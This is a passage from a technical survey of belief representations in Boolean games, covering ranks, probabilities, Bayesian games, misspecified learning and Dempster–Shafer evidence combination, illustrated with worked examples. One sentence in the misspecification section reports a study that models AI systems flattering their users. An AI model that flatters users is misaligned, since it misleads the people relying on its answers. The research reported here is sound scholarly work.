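If the report is "dishonest", the landlord raises the best remaining possibility, 0.75, to 1 and leaves the 0.25 as it is. (This is the usual rule when only the order of the degrees matters. Dividing both by 0.75, the counterpart of subtracting ranks, would turn the 0.25 into a third.) Accepting a dishonest tenant, who will not pay, is now worth 0.25 to her, and refusing is worth 0.5, so she refuses. If the report is "honest", the possibility of a mistake lowers the value of accepting to 0.5. She is indifferent, and the plan in which she accepts is part of an equilibrium.

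Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard in these games, even with two players who know nothing about each other. The input is a full table of payoffs instead of formulas. Without private information, an algorithm could check every outcome in the table in polynomial time. Private information makes the problem harder because each player must plan an action for every message it might receive. With four messages and ten actions, each player has 10,000 plans, and two players have 100 million combinations.

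To avoid listing them, Ben Amor and colleagues translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints on yes-or-no and continuous variables. They tested it on three types of randomly generated games. For two players with four messages and ten actions each, a commercial solver took about 0.1 to 1.1 seconds on average, while their other method, which treats every pair of player and message as a separate player, exceeded the ten-minute limit. But the solver also exceeded the limit for seven players with three messages and only two actions each.

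### Do people think in ranks?

In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) tested whether ranks describe people's beliefs. In one of their six experiments, students at the University of Waterloo played hide-and-seek against computer opponents in a three-room dollhouse. Each opponent chose rooms with fixed probabilities, such as 80, 15 and 5 per cent, which the students had to learn over 70 turns of seeking and 70 of hiding.

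After each opponent, the students rated for each room, from 0 to infinity, how strongly they disbelieved that the opponent would be there and how strongly they disbelieved that the opponent would not. The difference between the two ratings gave a single rank running from disbelief to belief. The students also estimated the probabilities in a separate questionnaire, and Go and Anderson randomised the order of the two questionnaires. They recruited 268 students and analysed the answers of 201.

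Ranks correlated with the true probabilities at 0.77, and stated probabilities at 0.87. Ranks did better in a separate comparison, which Go and Anderson made only for the opponent who used all three rooms equally often.

| Answers that matched the equal probabilities | Ranks | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 56% | 31% |
| Seeking | 58% | 34% |

Go and Anderson conclude that ranks aligned more closely with the truth, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. A student can rank the three rooms as equal by giving them all the same number, even 0, and a student who had learnt nothing might do the same. Expressing equality in probabilities takes three numbers close to one third. The correlations cover all the opponents and favour probabilities, although they may understate how well ranks did, because ranks have no upper limit and need not rise in proportion to probability.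 Go and Anderson acknowledge that their exclusions may also have helped probabilities, since they removed students only for extreme errors in their probability answers.

Their other experiments raise a more basic problem. The rank of "A or B" should be the lower of the ranks of A and B, but people usually gave a rank between the two. They mostly avoided disbelieving both a statement and its negation, except in a lottery, where many disbelieved both that they would win and that they would lose. None of the experiments tested how people revise a firm belief after a surprise, which is what Spohn designed ranks to explain.

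### What ranks cannot add up

Taking the lower rank also limits an agent that follows the theory perfectly. Suppose a walker has to cross fifty bridges and gives rank 3 to each one being out. "At least one bridge is out" then also has rank 3, so the walker is as sure of the whole route as of any single bridge. If each bridge independently had a 2 per cent chance of being out, the chance that at least one was out would be about 64 per cent.

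The two theories differ in how they combine weak pieces of evidence. Suppose Bob gives rank 3 to "Alice does not like me" and thinks that a cold reply from her would have rank 1 if she liked him and rank 0 if she did not. In ranking theory, the ranks of the replies add up if he treats them as independent, so after three cold replies he has no opinion, and after the fourth he believes that she does not like him. Possibilistic logic keeps only the strongest of several reasons for the same conclusion, so a hundred cold replies would count for no more than one.

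Ranks also do not determine an expected payoff, because calculating one requires probabilities, and a rank of 2 could stand for a probability of one in ten or one in a thousand. If the price of an evening at the pub rises from 10 to 10,000, the order of Bob's four possible results stays the same, and his ranks don't determine how much more certain he should be before he goes.

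## Probability distributions and Bayesian games

If Bob has probabilities instead of ranks, he can work out whether the chance of Alice's company is worth the price of the drinks. Grant and colleagues leave probabilistic beliefs to future work, but their utilities need only a small extension. Let P_i be player i's probability distribution. It gives every valuation of the environment variables a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a formula is the sum of the numbers of the valuations that satisfy it. For a given outcome, P_i(γ_i) is then the probability that player i gives to its goal. The player expects 1 + μ_i − c_i with that probability and −c_i otherwise, so its expected utility is

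P_i(γ_i) × (1 + μ_i − c_i) + (1 − P_i(γ_i)) × (−c_i) = (1 + μ_i) × P_i(γ_i) − c_i.

The player incurs c_i whether or not it succeeds, so the probability applies only to the value of success, 1 + μ_i. If P_i assigns probability 1 to a single valuation, the formula reduces to the subjective utility of a player with a belief function.

### How sure Bob has to be

Let p be Bob's probability that Alice likes him. Achieving his goal is worth 11 to him, and going out costs 10.

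| | Bob goes to the pub | Bob stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is at the pub | 11p − 10 | 0 |
| Alice is at home | −10 | 11p |

If Alice is at home, Bob stays at home. If she is at the pub, he gains by joining her only if p is greater than 10/11 (about 0.909). At or below this threshold, he never gains by going out, so "Alice at the pub, Bob at home" is stable without any announcement. Above it, he tries to match her choice, and the game has no stable outcome.

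A principal can therefore keep Bob at home without convincing him that Alice dislikes him. If p is 0.95, the odds that she likes him are 19 to 1, and Bob stays at home once they fall to 10 to 1. Evidence that is 1.9 times as likely if she does not like him as if she does is enough to lower the odds that far.

Expected utility also gives a meaning to the random choices that Nash's theorem requires. If p is 0.95, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice goes to the pub with probability of about 0.98 and Bob with probability 1/22. Each is then indifferent between the pub and home.

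With probabilities, players can hedge according to how uncertain they are. The walker wants an umbrella if it rains and a sunhat if it doesn't. Each item taken reduces the payoff by 1, so success is worth 3. Taking both gives 1 for certain, and taking only the umbrella gives an expected 3r − 1, where r is the probability of rain. The walker takes only the umbrella if r is above 2/3, only the sunhat if r is below 1/3, and both in between, whereas a pessimist unsure of the weather always takes both.

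### What a goal is worth

The threshold of 10/11 depends on the 1 in 1 + μ_i, whose size did not matter before. Grant and colleagues describe utility as "simply a numeric way of capturing an agent's preferences", and any positive number k in place of the 1 would capture the same preferences between outcomes. But Bob's threshold would then be 10/(10 + k), which is 0.909 if k is 1, 0.5 if k is 10, and 0.1 if k is 90. These three versions of Bob make the same choices when they are certain about Alice, but not when p is 0.8.

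The term μ_i also makes an agent's choices depend on options it would never use. Suppose Bob could also take a taxi ride that costs 100 and does nothing for his goal. He would never take it, but it raises μ_B to 110 and the value of success to 111. His threshold falls to 10/111, or about 0.09, so he would go to the pub even when success is unlikely. Because μ_B also rises with the pub's price, Bob would still go at a price of 10,000 if p were above 0.9999. If success were worth a fixed 11, he would never pay more than 11 for it.

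The modeller must therefore decide how much each goal is worth. The standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to find the chance of success at which the player is indifferent between paying a given amount and not paying. If Bob would pay 10 for an even chance of success but not for a smaller one, success is worth 20 to him.

Goals also lose their strict priority over costs. At p = 0.9, Bob expects −0.1 from joining Alice, so he gives up a 90 per cent chance of achieving his goal to save the price of the drinks. A modeller could restore the priority by having players compare probabilities of success first and consider costs only to break ties. That rule is a convenient simplification when beliefs are definite, but with probabilities it makes players reckless, since Bob would pay 10,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of achieving his goal.

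### Being wrong by degrees

Suppose Bob assigns a probability p of 0.95 to Alice liking him, she does not, and he joins her at the pub. He expected a payoff of 11 × 0.95 − 10 = 0.45 but gets −10. Staying at home would have given him 0, so his belief has left him 10 worse off. If p had been 0.85, he would still have thought it very likely that Alice liked him, but he would have stayed at home and lost nothing.

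A probability of 0.95 allowed for one failure in twenty, so it was not obviously a mistake. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 95 per cent of the statements he gives a probability of 0.95 turn out to be true. Suppose Bob makes this judgement about a hundred people and joins each of them at the pub. He gains 1 for each success and loses 10 for each failure.

| How many of the hundred like him | Bob's total |
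|---|---|
| 95 | 45 |
| 91 | 1 |
| 90 | −10 |
| 80 | −120 |

One evening is too little evidence to judge whether Bob is well calibrated, but a single forecast can still be scored, for example by the logarithmic penalty −ln q, where q is the probability he gave to what actually happened. If Bob gave probability p to Alice liking him and she does not, then q = 1 − p. His penalty is 0.69 for p = 0.5, 3.0 for p = 0.95, and infinite for p = 1.

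When Bob hears an announcement, he conditions on it: he removes the valuations in which it is false and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. The order of announcements makes no difference. A true announcement never lowers the probability of the actual valuation, because Bob divides that probability by at most 1. But it can lower the probability he assigns to the true value of a single variable. Suppose he also has a belief about whether Alice asked after him last week. She did, out of politeness.

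| Valuation | Before | After hearing that she asked |
|---|---|---|
| Likes him, asked | 0.60 | 0.952 |
| Likes him, did not ask | 0.20 | removed |
| Does not like him, asked (actual) | 0.03 | 0.048 |
| Does not like him, did not ask | 0.17 | removed |

His probability that she likes him rises from 0.8 to about 0.95 and crosses the threshold. The announcement was true and he was never certain of anything false, but the announcement made him more wrong about the variable that matters to him and made a stable outcome unstable.

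### Probability zero

Besides risking an infinite penalty, setting p = 1 can cause problems in updating. The probability of a valuation v after an announcement A is P(v ∧ A)/P(A). If v had probability zero, the numerator is zero, so no announcement can raise its probability. If A had probability zero, the result is 0/0 and conditioning is undefined. This happens when Bob is certain that Alice likes him and hears from her friend that she does not. He faces the same problem as with an empty set of valuations, because probability zero, unlike a rank, does not indicate which excluded valuation is the most plausible.

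If Bob gives zero probability to "Alice does not like me", no number of cold replies from her can change his mind. Any positive probability avoids this. Suppose he starts at one in a million, and each cold reply is three times as likely if she does not like him, independently of the others. His probability p that she likes him is still 0.94 after ten cold replies, but after eleven it is 0.85 and he stays at home.

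### Harsanyi's types

So far P_i covers only environment variables. Alice also has to predict whether Bob will go out, which depends on p, and she may not know p. She therefore needs a probability distribution over p, Bob may need one over Alice's distribution, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blames this infinite regress for the theory's slow progress up to then.

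Harsanyi's solution is to give each player a type, which sums up everything the player knows privately, including its own payoffs and its beliefs about others. The game begins with a lottery that assigns the types. Everyone knows the lottery's probabilities, called the common prior, but each player sees only its own type. A player conditions the common prior on its type to get its beliefs about the other players' types, and this also determines its beliefs about those players' beliefs, at every level. This turns a game whose rules the players do not fully know into one whose rules they know but whose moves they have not all seen.

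Ignorance about the consequences of actions, players' preferences or the available actions can all be expressed as ignorance about payoffs. For instance, an action that may be unavailable can be modeled as one that may have a very low payoff. Ignorance about an environment variable can be expressed the same way, because the variable affects payoffs through the goals. Harsanyi notes that players may also know the order of someone's preferences without knowing how much risk that person would take. In Bob's case, this is uncertainty about k in his threshold.

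A strategy in such a Bayesian game specifies a choice for each type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, no player of any type expects to gain by changing only their own choice. In one example, Alice has the goal ALB ↔ (PA ↔ PB), so she wants Bob's company if she likes him and wants to avoid him if she does not. The lottery makes ALB true with a probability of 0.95, and only Alice sees the result. This game has two equilibria in which no type randomizes.

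| | Bob | Alice, if she likes him | Alice, if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pub equilibrium | pub | pub | home |
| Home equilibrium | home | home | pub |

In the pub equilibrium, Bob expects 0.45 from going and 0 from staying home. If Alice turns out not to like him, he drinks alone and is 10 worse off, but he has been unlucky rather than mistaken. This equilibrium exists only if the probability that Alice likes him is at least 10/11, while the home equilibrium exists at any probability.

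Players could also choose a complete strategy before seeing their types. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) explains that the two ways of planning lead to the same equilibria if players share a prior and maximise expected payoffs. They may lead to different equilibria if players are averse to risk.

A common prior cannot produce the deluded Bob of the original story, who is certain that Alice likes him while she knows that she does not. Any situation that can actually arise has positive probability in the lottery, and that probability remains positive after Bob conditions on the type he has in that situation. Bob can therefore be wrong when he assigns probability 0.95 to Alice liking him, but not when he is certain of it.

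### Players who start from different priors

*Data as Commodity* (2025) notes that under a common prior, differences in belief must come from differences in information, "never from differences in the underlying model of the world". Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that players with a common prior cannot agree to disagree, meaning that if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Purely speculative bets between such players are impossible for a similar reason. Suppose Alice's friend offers Bob an even bet that Alice does not like him. If Bob and the friend share a prior, the offer is itself evidence about Alice's feelings, and Bob should consider what the friend knows. If their priors differ, he may attribute the offer to the friend's pessimism. If he then still believes with probability p = 0.95 that Alice likes him, he expects a net gain of 0.90 for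 every 1 he stakes, and the friend also expects to profit.

Economists have mostly assumed common priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have personal utilities but resist personal probabilities, although Leonard Savage's theory derives both from a person's choices. Harsanyi, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, recommends a common prior unless there are special reasons against it, but also extends his theory to players without one.

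Shared evidence can widen a disagreement between people who interpret it differently. Suppose Bob thinks that Alice is shy and replies coldly to men she likes, while her friend thinks she replies coldly to men she dislikes. Each cold reply then makes Bob more confident that Alice likes him and her friend less confident. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, test the usual defence of common priors, which is that shared experience eventually removes disagreement. They point out that existing results assume people are certain how to interpret what they see.

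The definition of equilibrium does not need a common prior, because each type uses only its own beliefs. In *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, Kojevnikov and Song (2025) prove that an equilibrium exists for a wide class of such games if some reference distribution, under which the players' types are independent, gives positive probability to every event that any player thinks can happen. Such a distribution always exists when there are finitely many types, as in a finite Boolean game. One can then treat each type as a separate player and apply Nash's theorem. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* stresses that allowing different priors does not make every outcome possible. Without a common prior, however, the modeller must specify a separate distribution for each player and can no longer explain a disagreement by differences in what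 the players have seen.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

An agent that observes the world repeatedly can learn from its errors if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that under this condition, usually called a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The condition is hard to guarantee in games because the other players are also learning, and the agent's hypotheses have to cover how they learn.

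Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that without a grain of truth, the agent becomes certain in the long run of the hypothesis whose forecasts have the lowest average logarithmic penalty. This happens because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by e to the power of the difference between their total penalties on the observations so far. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis is the amount by which its average penalty exceeds that of the true probabilities. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give the modern version of the result, which is that belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence among those the agent has not excluded.

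Berk showed that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, an agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose Bob is sure that Alice smiles at three quarters of their meetings if she likes him and at one quarter if she does not. She actually smiles at half of them, as she does with everyone. Each smile triples Bob's odds that she likes him, and each meeting without one divides them by three. After 100 meetings, the numbers of smiles and non-smiles typically differ by about eight, which gives odds of 6,561 to 1 that she likes him or that she does not. Bob is almost always nearly certain, but he keeps switching between the two conclusions forever. If she smiled at 60 per cent of their meetings, he would become permanently certain that she liked him, even though both of his hypotheses would be wrong about how often she smiles. Bervoets, Faure and Renou find that an agent whose candidate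 models are all wrong may even benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

In many problems, an agent's actions determine what it observes, so an agent acting on a false belief shapes the evidence for that belief. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a steady state for this situation. Each player has a set of hypotheses about the consequences of its actions, and the truth may lie outside that set. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, and its belief gives positive probability only to the hypotheses that diverge least from the data generated by the players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium instead requires each player's belief to be correct.

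In the main example, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − b × price. The values a = 42 and b = 4 would fit perfectly, but the monopolist considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. It then expects to sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so it wants to raise the price. If it always charges 10, it earns 20, but every best-fitting hypothesis predicts a revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so it wants to cut the price. Neither price is a steady state, much as no pair of choices was stable in the pub game, although the monopolist has no opponent. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36 and believes that a = 40 and b =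 10/3.

| Price | Actual average sales | Actual revenue | Sales the monopolist expects | Revenue it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 68 | 33⅓ | 66⅔ |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 6⅔ | 66⅔ |

The monopolist expects the same revenue from both prices, so it is willing to mix them. Its actual revenue, averaged over both prices, is also 66⅔, so its total revenue gives it no reason to doubt its belief. It could find the error only by comparing forecast and actual sales at each price separately. The false belief costs it 1⅓ per period compared with always charging 2.

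A wrong model can still lead to the right choice if it is accurate about what that choice depends on. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a worker who pays progressive taxes but believes that the tax rate on additional income is the same at every income. If the worker fits a straight line to the tax bills, the line has the right slope near the worker's actual income, so the worker chooses the right amount of effort. A worker who instead mistakes the average rate for the rate on additional income works too much.

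Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has a Berk–Nash equilibrium and that if players' behaviour converges, it converges to one. They assume that some hypothesis gives positive probability to everything that can happen. Behaviour need not converge, however. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites Yaw Nyarko's 1991 result that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can cycle forever, and a 2021 proof that learning can settle only on "uniform" equilibria, in which the action is optimal under every best-fitting belief. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the possible equilibria further for agents with a continuum of hypotheses.

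The players in these models never suspect that their own models are wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that in Berk–Nash equilibrium only the outside analyst considers this possibility, and develops an equilibrium concept for players who consider it themselves.

Even a very small error about how evidence arises can cause lasting mistakes. In an example from *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), people choose in turn between two actions, 0 and 1, and try to learn from earlier choices which is right. Nobody sees those who chose 0, and each person who chose 1 has a small chance of going unseen. If people know this chance, they eventually learn which action is right. If they assume it is zero, they take every unseen person for someone who chose 0. When 1 is the right action, their probability of choosing wrongly never falls to zero, however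 small the actual chance of going unseen.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses Berk–Nash equilibrium to model AI systems that flatter their users. It finds that an agent with a correct model would almost always have exactly one stable behaviour, while an agent with a wrong model can have two, or can switch endlessly between them.

A correct model does not guarantee learning either. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses x and observes y = α + βx plus noise. The agent knows that the relation has this form and excludes no values of α and β. For example, a firm might choose its advertising budget x to maximise expected sales minus costs. Suppose α and β are both 10 and the campaign costs x²/2. The best budget is 10, for a profit of 60. If the firm instead believes that α is 26 and β is 8, it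 sets a budget of 8 and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Actual sales average 10 + 10 × 8 = 90, which matches the forecast, so the firm has no reason to revise its beliefs, even though its average profit is only 58.

Kaji and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the firm almost never learns the true values of α and β. Changes in its beliefs make it vary its budget, but these variations shrink as its beliefs settle and become too small to separate α from β. The firm in the example ends up overconfident about its sales without advertising, while another firm with the same prior may end up underconfident because its early sales were different. The result also covers automated systems, including AI agents, that maximise a per-period objective. An agent that looks ahead would value experiments for the information they provide, but *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models,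 Part II* (2026) finds that such an agent can also rationally stop short of learning the truth.

### What probabilities cost

A distribution over m binary environment variables takes 2^m − 1 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the last one follows from the others. If the variables are independent, m numbers are enough. A Bayesian network covers the cases in between by linking each variable to those that directly influence it and storing the variable's probability for each combination of their values. If no variable has more than three direct influences, twenty variables need at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers.

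The probability of a goal can be hard to compute even when the distribution has a short description. If all valuations are equally likely, for example, the agent has to count those that satisfy the goal, which is #P-hard. Deciding whether the probability exceeds a given threshold, as Bob has to do with his 10/11, is PP-complete. Restricting goals to disjunctive normal form made the problems easier for belief functions, but it does not help here, because counting the valuations that satisfy such a formula is still #P-hard.

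The agent can often estimate the probability that its goal holds with little computation, by drawing random valuations from its distribution and counting how often it does. About 18,500 draws give the probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the number of variables, which is enough to decide Bob's choice unless the true probability is very close to 10/11. Sampling works less well after a surprising announcement. If the announcement had a probability of one in a million, the agent has to discard almost every draw, and finding even one valuation that satisfies the announcement can be as hard as the satisfiability problem.

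Checking whether an outcome is stable also becomes harder when the distribution is described compactly. An algorithm can still try to prove an outcome unstable by guessing a player and a better choice for that player, but it must then compare two probabilities to check the guess. The stability check is complete for coNP^PP, which is coNP with instant answers to PP problems. If the distribution is written out in full, the agent can add up the numbers in time proportional to their length, and the complexity classes are the same as for belief functions.

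The hardness proof starts with any formula φ over one player's variables and environment variables, where each environment variable is true with probability one half. The player also has an extra variable a and the goal (a ∧ φ) ∨ (¬a ∧ z), where z is another such environment variable, and all actions are free. If a is false, the player succeeds with probability exactly one half. An outcome in which a is false is unstable exactly when some choice of the player's other variables makes φ true with probability above one half. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP^PP-complete problem. By Toda's theorem, checking stability is therefore at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including the stability problems for pessimists whose sets are given as formulas.

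Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a Bayesian game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, even with two players and a table of payoffs. A Bayesian game can be turned into an ordinary game whose actions are complete strategies, but the *BAGG Poster* notes that this makes the description exponentially longer. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Bayesian Action-Graph Games*, avoid this step by storing the distribution over types as a Bayesian network and the payoffs in a graph that records which actions affect which others. Their format can represent any Bayesian game, and it is compact if players are interchangeable, types are independent, or payoffs depend on few actions. Under further conditions, their algorithm computes expected utilities in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium still takes a lot of computation, and Antos and Pfeffer,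 in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, note that it takes even more if the model drops the assumption of a common prior, as is sometimes necessary to describe a real system faithfully.

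## Dempster–Shafer functions: weight on sets of valuations

With a Dempster–Shafer function, an agent can give weight to a set of valuations without dividing that weight among them. The function can therefore distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence, whereas a probability of one half may reflect either. Dempster developed the idea in the 1960s for statistical inference, and Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

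Suppose Carol, a mutual friend, tells Bob that Alice likes him, and Bob thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Carol knows. If she does, ALB is true, but if she is only guessing, ALB may be true or false. Bob therefore puts weight 0.8 on the set that contains only "true" and 0.2 on the set that contains both values. He puts no weight on "false" alone, because a guess by Carol is not evidence that Alice does not like him.

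### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives every set of valuations a number from 0 to 1. The empty set gets 0, and the numbers add up to 1. The mass of a set is the weight of the evidence that places the actual valuation somewhere in that set and says nothing more specific. Two measures follow from m:

- The belief Bel(A) is the total mass of the sets in which A is true throughout.
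- The plausibility Pl(A) is the total mass of the sets in which A is true in at least one valuation. It equals 1 − Bel(¬A).

Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes the Dempster–Shafer function Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence implies A, and Pl(A) as the probability that the evidence does not contradict A. After Carol's remark, Bel(ALB) is 0.8 and Pl(ALB) is 1. One can read these as lower and upper bounds on a probability, since Bob would reach 0.8 by moving all of the undecided 0.2 to "false" and 1 by moving it all to "true".

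Most of the earlier representations are special cases.

| Where the mass lies | What it represents |
|---|---|
| All on one valuation | A belief function β_i |
| All on one set | A set of possible worlds |
| Only on single valuations | A probability distribution, with Bel equal to Pl |
| On sets nested inside one another | A possibility distribution, with Bel as necessity and Pl as possibility |

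For instance, the nation with two neighbours puts mass 0.6 on "both are armed" and 0.4 on the set of three valuations in which at least one neighbour is armed. This gives the same degrees of certainty as before.

The next table shows how the masses differ between balanced evidence and missing evidence. In *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) give the ability to represent this difference as one reason for using Dempster–Shafer functions in games.

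| Bob's evidence | Mass on "true" | Mass on "false" | Mass on both | Bel(ALB) | Pl(ALB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak and balanced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Conclusive in total, and balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carol's remark | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

### How much evidence Bob needs

To choose an action, Bob needs a rule for the undecided mass. The lower expectation takes the worst payoff within each set and averages these payoffs by mass, so it combines the pessimistic rule for sets with expected utility. In a Boolean game, the worst payoff in a set is that of success only if the goal holds throughout the set. Player i's lower expectation is therefore

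(1 + μ_i) × Bel_i(γ_i) − c_i,

which is the formula for expected utility with belief in place of probability.

If Alice is at the pub, joining her is worth 11 × Bel(ALB) − 10 to Bob. He goes only if his belief in ALB exceeds 10/11, however high its plausibility is. The threshold would be the same for a probability. Carol's remark gives Bel(ALB) = 0.8, so going is worth −1.2 and Bob stays at home, and "Alice at the pub, Bob at home" is stable.

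The lower expectation is also called the Choquet integral with respect to Bel. It can be computed directly from Bel by starting with the worst payoff and adding each step up to the next better payoff, multiplied by the belief that the result will be at least as good as the higher payoff. Bob has only one step, from −10 to 1, so his lower expectation is −10 + 11 × Bel(ALB).

Other rules treat the undecided mass differently. Suppose Bob trusts Carol a little more, so that Bel(ALB) is 0.85 and Pl(ALB) is still 1.

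| Rule | Undecided mass counts as | Value of joining Alice | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expectation | The worst case | −0.65 | home |
| Pignistic rule | An equal share for each valuation | 0.175 | pub |
| Upper expectation | The best case | 1 | pub |

A player can also take a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Bob then joins Alice if he gives the worst case a weight below about 0.61. Denœux calls the lower expectation pessimistic. Grabisch and Lorenzini write that it produces a "risk loving attitude", but the table shows the reverse, since Bob refuses the gamble only under this rule.

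### Combining evidence

Suppose a second friend, Dave, also has an opinion, and Bob thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Dave knows. If the two friends are independent, the probability is 0.56 that both know, 0.24 that only Carol knows, 0.14 that only Dave knows, and 0.06 that neither knows. If both say that Alice likes Bob, the first three cases support the claim, so his belief in it rises to 0.94 and he goes to the pub, although neither report alone would have been enough.

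If Dave says that she does not like him, they cannot both know. Dempster's rule of combination discards that case and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.44. Bob then has mass 0.55 on "true", 0.32 on "false" and 0.14 on both. In general, the rule intersects every set from one source with every set from the other and multiplies their masses:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose intersection is A] / (1 − K).

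K is the conflict, the sum of the products for which B and C have no valuation in common. The sources can be combined in any order, but the rule assumes they are independent. If Dave is repeating what Carol told him, the rule counts the same evidence twice, and Bob goes to the pub on the basis of one rumour.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, made a well-known objection in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) works through the arithmetic of his example. One doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, and another gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of their weights on it is 0.0001. K is 0.9999, so dividing by 1 − K gives the tumour a combined weight of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

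Bayes' rule gives the same answer if one treats the doctors' numbers as independent evidence, because each doctor completely rules out the other's favourite diagnosis. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) traces the result to the assumption that both sources are fully reliable and describes the usual remedy of discounting each source before combining them. If each doctor has a one-in-ten chance of being uninformative, belief in the tumour falls from 1 to about 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get 0.47 each. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance lowers belief in the tumour to 0.06.

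*DSmT*, which proposes a rival rule, objects that a similar repair by Rolf Haenni solves only a modified example, not the original one. That is true, but the original requires doctors who cannot be wrong. A more practical difficulty is that someone has to estimate each source's reliability, and a user who forgets to do so gets a confident answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Conflict as a warning of error

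In *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (1992), Philippe Smets proposed leaving out the division. In his transferable belief model, conflicting mass stays on the empty set. Zadeh's patient then has mass 0.0001 on the tumour and 0.9999 on the empty set, which makes the disagreement obvious. Smets argues that the division hides this conflict and can mislead.

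An announcement works the same way. The agent removes the valuations in which the announcement A is false from every set, and each set's mass moves to whatever is left of it. The mass on the empty set grows by Bel(¬A), the agent's earlier belief that A was false. If A is true, this increase equals the weight the agent had given to a falsehood. For example, if Bob believes ALB to degree 0.95 and Alice's friend tells him the truth, 0.95 moves to the empty set.

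*About Updating*, a 1991 paper, points out that this version always gives a result, whereas the version with division fails if the announcement had plausibility zero. If Bob had put all his mass on "true", he ends up with all of it on the empty set. He can tell that his evidence was wrong, but he has no basis for a choice until he discards or discounts a source.

When the principal is truthful, mass on the empty set is a reliable sign of error, but it appears only after the principal has spoken, so the deluded Bob has none before that. Two friends who make the same mistake also produce no conflict. When fallible sources disagree, the mass does not show which is wrong, and Smets says that resolving the conflict takes information from outside the model. He also sees no sharp limit above which a conflict becomes unacceptable.

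False alarms are also possible. Suppose ten independent friends each put mass 0.9 on "she likes him" and 0.1 on "she does not". They agree completely, but the rule keeps only the cases in which all ten give the same answer. Those cases have a total mass of 0.35, and the other 0.65 goes to the empty set.

*Reasoning with Mass Distributions*, also from 1991, defends the division. It argues that mass on the empty set shows that some observations were inconsistent at the outset and does not describe the current situation, so keeping it there weakens belief in the remaining observations. For example, suppose that in the (r, s) game agent 1 has a source with reliability 0.9 for "at least one of r and s is true" and an independent rumour with reliability 0.6 for r. The principal then reveals that r is false.

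| Set | Mass before | Mass after, undivided | Mass after, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| r is true | 0.60 | moves to the empty set | – |
| r or s is true | 0.36 | 0.36, now on "s is true" | 0.90 |
| All valuations | 0.04 | 0.04, now on "r is false" | 0.10 |

Pursuing the goal reduces agent 1's utility by 1 and success adds 2, so the agent pursues it only if its belief in r ∨ s exceeds one half. After the division, its belief is 0.9, exactly the degree the good source supports, so it continues. If it acted on the undivided masses, it would give up because an unrelated rumour had proved false. The agent should therefore act on the divided masses and record the conflict separately, as a reason to re-examine the sources.

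### Games without a common prior

Most work that combines Dempster–Shafer functions with games is recent. In Grabisch and Lorenzini's Bel coalitional games, players can sign binding contracts to divide what they earn together. Their earnings depend on an unknown state of the world, which can be a valuation of environment variables, and a contract fixes each player's share in every state. A group blocks a contract if it can write one for itself that all its members strictly prefer. The contracts that no group blocks form the core.

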